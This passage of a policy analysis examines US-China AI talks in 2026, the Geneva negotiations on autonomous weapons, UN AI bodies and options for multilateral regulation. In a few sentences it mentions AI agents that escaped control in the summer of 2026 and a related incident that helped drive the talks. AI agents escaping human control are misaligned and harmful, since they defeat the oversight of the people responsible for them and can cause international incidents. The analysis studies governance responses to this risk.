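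China also continued to object to export controls. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should cooperate more on AI, and he opposed stretching the concept of security too far (Minh Phương, *Trung Quốc*, 2026). Chinese officials often use that phrase about technology restrictions.

### November in Shenzhen

Bessent set out the American aims in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But he also did not want anyone to have illusions about their differences, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

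The two sides' published aims are closest on testing. Abiri, the Peking University law professor who criticized deregulation, argued in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November that the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. Exchanging testing methods would be easier to agree on than a shared requirement. But the exchange carries some risk for a country that is ahead, because a rival that sees a good test for dangerous abilities also learns which abilities to look for.

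On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips and on Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad. Bessent was about to discuss shared risks with China, but his own department had directed and written the rule with the National Security Council, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

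Trump openly rejected multilateral regulation, which China wants more of, when he addressed the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as A News reported. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said that its "bad elements" needed careful management.

Trump was still willing to deal with Xi. He said afterwards that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", and on 20 November he announced "joint guardrails", according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). At the same press conference he said that "whoever wins SI wins". He seems to see no contradiction between a winner-take-all race with China and a few shared safety rules, and there is none as long as the rules don't affect who wins.

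The most substantial result may be an unwritten understanding about military AI. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and added that it should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA noted that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump they should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), but the quoted words don't mention military decisions.

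Bessent's two phrases also set different standards. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for orders would break a rule that people must take part in every military decision, but a rule about major actions would probably allow it. The word "involved" is also vague, since an officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's plan is involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, says that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than an opponent. He warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

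The understanding Bessent described is still too vague to count as more than an intention. If both leaders meant it and later wrote it down with definitions, it could restrict something their armed forces value. In the same month, American delegates in Geneva resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", which suggests he did not expect it to reduce America's lead.

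### Whether the dialogue has met

US and Chinese officials have met for the dialogue at least once, in New York on 20 September, a few days before the leaders formally announced it. That meeting led to the agreement on an incident channel and a further round of talks. The presidents discussed AI themselves in Shenzhen. Officials scheduled the next round for 27 November and were preparing it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue gets under way"), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

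No account of what happened on 27 November seems to be public, and neither government has announced a definition of an incident, a reporting deadline or the offices that would answer a call. After three years, the two governments have a named dialogue, a plan for a channel and an understanding about nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations will allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

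### High stakes, danger or trade

In November 2026, Trump was still saying that whoever won the AI race would win everything, yet his government had gone from ignoring the dialogue to helping run it. His view hadn't changed, so it can't explain this shift. The arrival of Mythos can at least partly explain it, since officials gave it as their reason and acted within weeks. The agents' escapes in the summer then gave both countries practical examples to discuss.

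Danger had much less effect on what the two countries were willing to limit. Between May and November, the evidence that AI agents could cause international incidents became far stronger, but the published agenda never included a cap on training, a limit on automated research or any other restriction on the most capable systems. Trump explained why when he said that he did not want to open up a lead. The record therefore supports both views, because danger led the two countries to discuss accidents while the high stakes kept the most capable systems out of the talks. Neither country has yet tested whether they are in a trust dilemma by offering to hold back if the other does.

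The change of government in January 2025 is another good explanation for the gap that followed, and Sullivan, who served the previous president, naturally stresses it. But the Geneva talks had failed before the election, and the United States returned to the subject under the same president who had dropped it.

Export controls explain more of the Chinese side. They dominated the Geneva meeting, and Beijing may have been more willing to talk in 2026 partly because Trump had relaxed some of them. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn’t taking the bait with Trump* says he weakened policies meant to slow China's technological progress, and he let American companies sell China more advanced chips in return for a share of the revenue. However, the new restrictions of 16 November didn't stop the Shenzhen meeting. Export controls are also hard to separate from perceptions of high stakes, because a government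 has little reason to deny a rival its best chips unless it thinks a lead in AI is worth protecting.

Trade bargaining is the strongest rival explanation for the talks. The same two officials lead the trade talks and the AI dialogue, and their first AI session took up part of a trade meeting. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wanted to prolong the truce in the trade war and head off new tariffs and export controls. Talking about AI safety would help China keep Trump friendly without conceding much, and it would give him an achievement to announce. On this view, the talks are partly a means to these other benefits, even if the officials discussing incidents are sincere.

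The two governments held trade talks throughout 2025 without starting an AI dialogue, so trade doesn't explain why they added AI to the agenda when they did. Trade may better explain why the dialogue has survived so far. At their September summit, the leaders extended the trade truce by two months, to about 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses and the AI dialogue continues, trade will look much less important to the dialogue.

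## The autonomous weapons talks of 2026

The United States and China kept limits out of their dialogue on AI. In Geneva, about 100 countries wanted binding limits on autonomous weapons, but the United States and Russia opposed those limits.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users of autonomous weapons probably won't know whom or what they will strike, or when and where, because the weapons choose their own targets. A drone that flew to an area and picked out vehicles to attack by itself would be an autonomous weapon. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* explains that the drones American forces flew over Afghanistan were not, because people chose the targets and decided when to fire. Autonomous weapons appeal to armed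 forces because they could react faster than people and keep soldiers out of danger. States still disagree about an exact definition, which Tsagas (2026), in *Fears of Helping the Enemy Are Blocking International Agreements on AI*, attributes partly to a fear that accepting one could restrict their own forces.

Experts and campaigners also disagree about whether anyone already uses these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wrote in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) that armies were deploying them, for example in Ukraine. But IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* cites a report by the news agency DPA that experts had no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use.

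### A convention that runs on consensus

The CCW dates from 1980 and consists of a general treaty and five protocols on weapons that governments consider excessively injurious, such as blinding lasers and booby traps. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to add another protocol. Under the consensus rule, all 128 members would have to accept it. If each member independently had a 99% chance of accepting a draft, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only 28%. Governments usually dislike blocking a text alone, so the real odds are better, but supporters still have to satisfy the most reluctant member.

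Members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. In 2018 the United States and Russia thwarted an attempt to move towards binding limits, according to Klare (2018). At the 2021 review conference, a majority wanted curbs, and Human Rights Watch (2021) held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing progress. The American delegation said a non-binding text would help clarify what international law requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. In November 2023, members told a group of government experts to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (Human Rights Watch, 2024).

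### The September report and the October vote

The experts finished in the early hours of 5 September 2026. Their report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that can't comply. The Dutch foreign minister, whose country chaired the talks, said all 128 members accepted it (The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

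Human Rights Watch (2026), a co-founder of Stop Killer Robots, reported that Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes that weakened the text. The final version leaves out references to the design and development of weapons, so it covers less of what happens before an army uses a weapon. Earlier drafts had covered all international law, but the final version mentions only international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also drops references to ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

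Support for treaty talks grew during 2026. At the start of the experts' first session that year, just over 40 states wanted to negotiate on the basis of the draft, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization. By September, 76 states did, including 70 CCW members, about 55% of the membership.

On 29 October, a much larger majority supported negotiations in a vote at the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority. The committee had voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

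| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | A report on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Talks in New York open to all states |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Completion of the experts' work, with a view to future negotiations |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Negotiations on rules |

The figures come from a United Nations press release for 2023, from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and from Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* for 2026. Support hardly changed as the resolutions became more demanding, but a committee vote commits a government to very little.

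In 2026 the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against the resolution. The United States had neither opposed nor abstained in 2023. Its position may have changed because the resolution was stronger, or because the country had a new president. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that in November 2025 the United States also opposed two resolutions mainly about understanding the risks of military AI. The one on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons passed by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions, while the more general one passed by 166 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Many governments were evidently more cautious when the subject was nuclear weapons.

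China abstained in both 2023 and 2026. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that Beijing is deliberately ambiguous. Beijing says it favours a binding instrument, but only once conditions are ripe.

### The review conference

Before the conference opened on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The United States had suggested taking five years to write non-binding guidelines.

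Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers, who include campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported the demand. Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report in Business Standard. Delegates did much of the drafting behind closed doors. Løvold gives the most detailed account of how the text changed.

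| When | What the draft would have told states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or one or more "instruments", mainly to clarify or codify existing law |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts |
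| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument |

By 2:00 on Saturday morning, supporters of a treaty had stopped insisting that the result be binding. Russia still reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", although the CCW's full title contains almost the same phrase. Both terms were gone by 3:30.

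Countries other than Russia may also have objected to the word "negotiate". But Reuters wrote that Russia's opposition had weakened the outcome, and advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

According to Anews, the experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. This goes a little further than the 2023 mandate, which required only elements of an instrument. Any member can still veto the result.

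Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". She admitted that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but said the path to one was "still open". According to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), she also regretted that the conference had not reviewed how well members were following the existing rules, as procedural disputes had used up the time.

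Campaigners were much less positive. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC said states had missed an opportunity. Diplomats who wanted a treaty sounded less gloomy. One told Reuters that the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Another, quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, said a protocol "remains a possibility, and with a short-term mandate".

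Both judgments of the mandate are reasonable. Supporters kept a short deadline and the possibility of a treaty but gave up any assurance of one.

### The military AI summit

Nine months earlier, in February 2026, governments had considered a broader, non-binding text at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in La Coruña, Spain. It affirmed the need for human oversight of military AI and called for risk assessments, thorough testing and openness about how armed forces make decisions with AI. Tsagas reports that fewer than half of the countries represented signed it. The United States and China both declined, although the United States had signed earlier REAIM commitments. Tsagas thinks their absence made other countries more hesitant.

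The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", because an enemy with fewer scruples could exploit any limits they accepted. This explains well why an army would be reluctant to restrain itself, but less well why a government would refuse to sign, since it could sign a non-binding text and still change course if its enemies ignored it. The countries that refused may have expected even a voluntary promise to create pressure at home or from allies. The American refusal also fits Trump's general opposition to multilateral regulation of AI.

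The American position in Geneva is also harder to accept at face value because the United States said it preferred guidelines to a treaty but had just turned down a set of guidelines. It may have disliked their content or wanted to write its own.

### Judging the conduct

Russia's procedural disputes and its delegate's reported lack of instructions are both signs of talks held for side effects. However, Russia had raised similar disputes before the new proposal, so they were not a response to it. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia's objections to observers in November 2024 forced that year's meeting of CCW members to continue informally.

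There is less evidence that Russia kept inventing new objections. Alternatives to "negotiate" were in the draft by Thursday evening, so Russia's refusal to accept that word on Saturday was probably not a surprise. Russia's limited concessions are more telling. The majority dropped the protocol, the binding status and the reference to prohibitions, and in return Russia agreed only to two more years of talks whose result it could veto. Russia would probably have failed the ICJ's 1969 test if the test had applied.

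The United States conceded more. It had asked for five years and a non-binding result, but accepted two years with the legal status left open. It also accepted the September report's statement on human control. If Washington means what Bessent said that week about human involvement in military decisions, a binding rule requiring human control over attacks should require it to give up fairly little. American officials could reply that courts and foreign governments would interpret a treaty, whereas Trump and Xi can interpret their own understanding as they like.

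China's good faith is the hardest to judge because China had to do so little. As long as Russia and the United States objected, Beijing could say it favoured a treaty in principle without finding out what it would have to give up under one. The consensus rule similarly protects any government that shares an objector's doubts but would prefer not to say so.

### War, existing law and the veto

Russia may have fought over procedure to avoid criticism of its war in Ukraine, especially from the European Union. On the opening day, a Russian delegate accused the EU of making "politically motivated statements". But avoiding criticism doesn't explain why Russia objected to the words "prohibitions and restrictions" in a private meeting five days later. Russia may also have wanted to avoid limits on weapons it could use in the war. Yet it had resisted treaty talks in 2018 and 2021, before the full-scale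 invasion of 2022, so the war can't be the whole explanation.

Russia says existing law is enough. In 2021 Russia, India and the United States all expressed doubts about the need for a new treaty, according to Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021), and Washington had pointed to possible benefits of the weapons, such as precision. Russia has made this argument for several years, which makes it more credible. But a government whose only objection was this could probably have accepted Thursday's idea of a text that mainly codified existing law, unless it feared that negotiators would add new rules. A government that wanted to keep its freedom to build these weapons would also say that existing law was enough, so the argument is weak evidence of Russia's motive.

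The consensus rule explains why a few objections could defeat a proposal with about 100 supporters, but not why those governments objected. Members have agreed on five protocols under the same rule. The rule also makes the outcome poor evidence of how high any state thinks the stakes are, because a government that can tolerate the criticism can block a text over a mild objection as well as over a perceived threat to its survival.

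The talks stalled over whether to negotiate at all, well before members had any rules to check compliance with. None of the reported objections concerned verification, although inspecting autonomous weapons would be difficult, since a software change might be enough to make a remotely piloted drone autonomous.

### Russia and Ukraine

Russia is not a leading developer of AI, so it was not protecting a lead. It could have feared that rules would make its disadvantage permanent, or valued autonomous weapons for their use in battle. Campaigners point out that these weapons are relatively cheap and could spread quickly. That would make them useful to a country that is behind in AI, but unlikely to give any country a lasting lead. Russia's refusal therefore only weakly supports the claim that states block talks because they expect the leader in AI to dominate everyone else.

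American resistance is also weak evidence for that claim. The United States leads in AI, but it has opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons under Biden and both Trump administrations. Its opposition began well before Trump started saying that whoever wins in AI wins everything.

Ukraine's position also complicates the claim. Ukraine is fighting for its survival in a war in which both sides rely heavily on drones, but it was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one, according to a report in the Ukrainian outlet LB.ua, which relied on The Guardian. If the report is right, a government can face extreme danger and still be open to rules on a weapon that might help it.

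Ukraine may have had other reasons for its position. It depends on European governments that want a treaty, and a protocol might restrain Russia. It could also expect Russia or the United States to block the proposal, so supporting it carried little risk. And "supported or accepted" could mean anything from campaigning for a treaty to not blocking it. A draft that banned weapons Ukraine was already using would be a much harder test of its position.

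## What multilateral AI regulation can achieve if leading states hold back

The Geneva talks were unusual because they dealt with military AI, which most international rules on AI exempt. No international rule limits how capable an AI system may become.

### What governments have agreed and what they left out

In September 2024, the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. Its parties promise to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States signed under Biden, but signing alone doesn't bind a country to the treaty. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is stricter. It bans some uses of AI and requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more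 than 10²⁵ operations.

The UN addresses civilian and military AI separately. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel and a yearly discussion on civilian AI, while its *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* deals with AI in armed forces.

| Text | What it covers | What it leaves out |
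|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | AI used by public authorities and their contractors; each party decides how to deal with other companies | "Matters relating to national defence"; parties may also exempt the protection of "national security interests" |
| EU AI Act | AI sold or used in the EU | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
| UN panel and dialogue | "the non-military domain" | AI "for military purposes" |
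| UN resolution on military AI | Military uses, from design to decommissioning | AI "in the civilian domain" |

These carve-outs depend on how AI is used, but the abilities that worry governments can serve both civilian and military uses. Suppose a company trains a model to write software and finds that it is also very good at breaking into networks. The AI Act covers the model if the company sells it in Europe, but not a version built only for an army. Both European texts also largely exempt research and testing before release, which is when a leading state would be building its lead.

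The carve-outs for defence and national security don't prove that governments thought AI would decide the balance of power. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 already excluded national defence, in almost the same words as its AI convention. EU treaties leave national security to the member countries, so the AI Act could hardly have covered it.

### The UN bodies and China's new organization

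In February 2026, the UN General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate told the UN not to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century" (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). Few official statements have linked a refusal to strategic stakes so directly. She also said Washington would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence (AP, 2026).

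But the panel has no authority over anyone. It writes one "non-prescriptive" report a year and can add shorter briefs. American officials may have feared what the panel could lead to, or the vote may have had more to do with the UN than with AI, since the Trump administration has left several international bodies.

The panel published a preliminary report shortly before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the report, the panel warned that safeguards could not keep up with AI's growing capabilities, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). In written submissions before the meeting, most groups ranked safety first, but governments ranked building their own AI capacity first.

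Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary by three legal scholars, puts the number at nearly 170. The scholars found that governments' statements offered very little on where to discuss AI's risks to peace and security, and they thought wider access to the technology was the one theme that could produce commitments. The chairs' summary also stresses unequal access to computing power and skills, according to UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

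The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs have to seek "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI. During its session that begins in September 2027, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue both bodies.

Support for the UN's role also depends on which state proposes it. In late November 2026 a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. Russia had written the draft, which supported the panel and the Dialogue, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026). EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the EU, which had welcomed the panel in February, objected to the draft along with the United States.

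China has meanwhile set up an organization of its own. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). These aims set no limit on what members may build. The founders include Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, and ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026).

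### Going ahead without the leading states

In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons revised their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, then invited governments to return to Ottawa a year later to sign a ban. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the treaty, after negotiations in which no country had a veto. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join, but the treaty's members have since destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled anti-personnel mines.

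The roughly 100 countries that want binding limits on autonomous weapons could adopt a treaty among themselves without persuading the United States or Russia. The treaty would bind only the countries that joined, but it might make the weapons harder for others to justify. The landmine ban seems to have had some influence of this kind. In 2014 President Obama restricted American use of anti-personnel mines to the Korean peninsula. Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022.

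Members may also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland, which all border Russia, announced that they would withdraw from the landmine treaty. They had joined when war seemed unlikely, but reconsidered after Russia, which was never a member, invaded Ukraine. Governments that agree to ban autonomous weapons may similarly withdraw once they expect to need them.

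The landmine model is much less suited to the most capable AI. Dozens of countries had mines to destroy, but a cap on the largest training runs would restrict almost nobody unless the United States and China accepted it. The United States might also try to stop such a treaty. When Trump rejected global regulation in Shenzhen, he added that "we won't allow that to happen", according to ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*.

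The EU's large market gives it some power over companies in countries that stay out. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow its voluntary code for general-purpose models, according to Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, published by the London research institute Chatham House. But they add that the EU's AI Act hasn't become a model for the rest of the world, and that France and Germany lobbied to weaken its requirements for these models. A company could also keep its best system out of Europe, or use it only internally.

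### Narrowing the talks to shared dangers

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Radioactive fallout had alarmed people in many countries, and each government could detect such explosions from a distance. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those tests out of the treaty. The treaty did a great deal for public health, but the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after it than before.

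Talks on AI could concentrate on terrorists who want help making biological weapons, or on AI agents that escape control. Leaders could accept rules on these threats without changing their view of the stakes, because such rules need not affect who wins the AI race. Even so, progress may be slow. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

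Some dangerous AI capabilities are hard to separate from strategic competition between states. A government loses little by banning AI systems that help amateurs make a virus, but it may lose a great deal by banning agents that can break into well-defended networks, because its own armed forces want them. Rival states may each want to keep such a system even when both fear it.

Negotiators can avoid this problem by choosing subjects with little military value. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes child protection as a theme that stood out at the UN Dialogue. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists detailed commitments on child safety among advanced economies, including joint measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. These commitments are worth having, but they are weak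 evidence that governments would limit a technology they expect to use in war.

### Trading access for restraint

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and, in Article VI, a promise of disarmament talks. Nearly every country joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The two superpowers could support the treaty without valuing nuclear weapons any less, since it kept other countries from catching up.

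There is demand for a similar bargain on AI. At the UN Dialogue, governments mostly asked for access to AI. In Shanghai, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The United States and China could offer chips and models to countries that agreed to safety rules and let inspectors into their data centres.

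Competition between the United States and China could ruin a bargain in which countries accept rules in return for chips and models. Suppose a country values American chips and models at 10, but the attached rules reduce the deal's value to 6. If China offers a slightly worse package, worth 8, with no rules attached, the country will choose China. The United States would then have to drop its rules or lose a partner.

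India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A group of suppliers that included both the United States and the Soviet Union then agreed on common rules for nuclear exports. Rivals can therefore coordinate as sellers, at least when neither wants its customers to have nuclear weapons. In AI, however, the United States and China are both using access to their technology to win partners.

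This kind of bargain would do little to restrain the leading states. Washington could in theory offer China the American chips it wants in return for limits on training, but those chips would also help China break out of the agreement. A government that believed AI would give the winner a decisive advantage would be unlikely to take that risk.

### Pressure from middle powers and suppliers

Ireland proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, when it had neither nuclear weapons nor powerful allies. The UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution on the subject in 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Ireland helped put the idea on the agenda, but the treaty became possible only when the superpowers also wanted it.

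Middle powers have more to offer on AI. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that countries such as Canada, India, the Netherlands and Singapore can host talks on neutral ground, hold deciding votes in international bodies and control important parts of the supply chain. Some of their leaders want rules. According to Daily Sabah, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in November that the lack of global AI governance was an "enormous risk".

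Many middle powers worry more about losing access to AI than about the absence of rules. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Britain, like the United States, declined to sign a non-binding declaration that China signed. A spokesperson said Britain would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in UK national interests", according to eWeek's *US and UK Decline ‘Inclusive and Sustainable’ Paris AI Summit Declaration*.

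Suppliers have the most leverage. The Netherlands could let ASML sell its chip-making machines only to factories that reported where their chips went, which would help inspectors find hidden data centres. The Dutch government has already blocked sales of the most advanced machines to China, largely at Washington's request. Restricting sales to American customers would be much riskier, because ASML depends on American parts and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, relies on American protection even more.

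Pressure from countries that supply chips could in principle work without changing leaders' beliefs, because nobody can train large models without chips. But a president who thought national survival depended on those chips would probably retaliate hard against any ally that withheld them. High perceived stakes therefore make the suppliers' power more valuable but more dangerous to use.

### Clubs of allies

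On 15 November 2026 the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. All ten belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group founded in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (News, 2026) reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week.

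The signatories agreed to protect technologies whose "acquisition by hostile actors would confer a meaningful military or intelligence advantage". They also plan working groups on supply chains, security, AI adoption and "pro-innovation policy frameworks", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), which reproduces the declaration. The declaration doesn't mention China, but a Chinese spokesperson responded by criticizing closed and exclusive groups.

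The best argument for such a club is that it could build what a wider agreement would need. Members that track chips to prevent smuggling would learn how to track them for a treaty. Better security would also make it safer for the leading companies to slow down, because rivals would find it harder to catch up by stealing their work.

Earlier clubs developed differently. Twenty-three countries signed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and others could join by accepting its terms. It grew into the World Trade Organization, which now includes China and Russia. From 1949, the United States and its allies also ran a committee that restricted exports to keep technology from their adversary, the Soviet bloc. It closed in 1994, after the Cold War had ended.

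Pax Silica looks more like the export committee. The San Francisco Declaration places no limits on what members may build and sets no terms on which China could join. Leaders can support the club while still believing the stakes are very high, because fear of losing technological leadership is a large part of its appeal. For the same reason, it is likely to strengthen China's belief that talk of safety is a way to hold China back. Pax Silica could still become broader if its working groups wrote safety rules that bound American companies and that outsiders could adopt.

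### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding rules on AI may become possible only after a disaster. They argue that governments should have draft treaties, trained experts and emergency contacts ready in case one happens. One of their examples is a 2016 agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, climate-warming gases used in refrigerators. An American-led draft had existed for years, so governments could act fairly quickly once they were ready to agree.

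After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments agreed by September on a convention requiring countries to warn others of such accidents. Negotiators could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before.

A crisis doesn't always lead to rules. Wilkinson and colleagues compare three:

- **The financial crisis of 2007–08** hit all the major economies at once. Central banks and finance ministries already had the authority to respond, and governments later adopted stricter rules for banks.
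- **The WannaCry cyberattack of 2017** infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led to reforms in Britain but few international rules, because no international body had the job of responding.
- **The Covid-19 pandemic** killed millions of people, but governments argued about its origins and competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate them.

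They conclude that a crisis is most likely to lead to lasting rules if its cause is clear, it hurts all the major powers about equally, the public trusts experts in the field, and suitable institutions already exist. This is plausible, but only the financial crisis met all these conditions and produced strong international rules. An AI accident may well hurt the major powers less equally. For example, if an American system shut down Chinese hospitals, Beijing might suspect an attack.

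The events of 2026 give the argument limited support. Claude Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face brought the United States and China back to talks but produced no binding rules between them. That fits the argument, because the known damage was limited and fell unevenly.

A disaster could also raise the stakes. An accident that disabled a country's banks would show how dangerous AI was and how useful it could be as a weapon. In the earlier calculation, a government with a 60% chance of winning preferred an agreement once the risk of catastrophe passed 2% if the prize was worth 100, or 27% if it was worth 1,000. Suppose an accident raises the government's estimate of the risk from 5% to 15% and its estimate of the prize from 100 to 1,000. The government would then refuse an agreement it would have accepted before the accident.

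Advance drafting is also limited by the leading states' reluctance to negotiate. Wilkinson and colleagues say that governments must first agree on a draft's main obligations and, broadly, on how to enforce them. If the leading states won't do this, others can still prepare a text, but there is little reason to expect those states to adopt it in an emergency. Preparation can begin before leaders change their beliefs, but a treaty limiting their best systems would probably require that change. Setting up emergency contacts and teams of experts is safer, because these would be useful even if no treaty followed.

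### Whether partial rules help or get in the way

Supporters of partial rules say these rules give later negotiators something to build on. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations only triggers safety duties, but it shows that lawmakers can define a large training run in a way companies can apply. A future treaty could use the same measure to cap the size of training runs. The UN panel might also give governments a description of the risks that doesn't come from an American company or a Chinese ministry.

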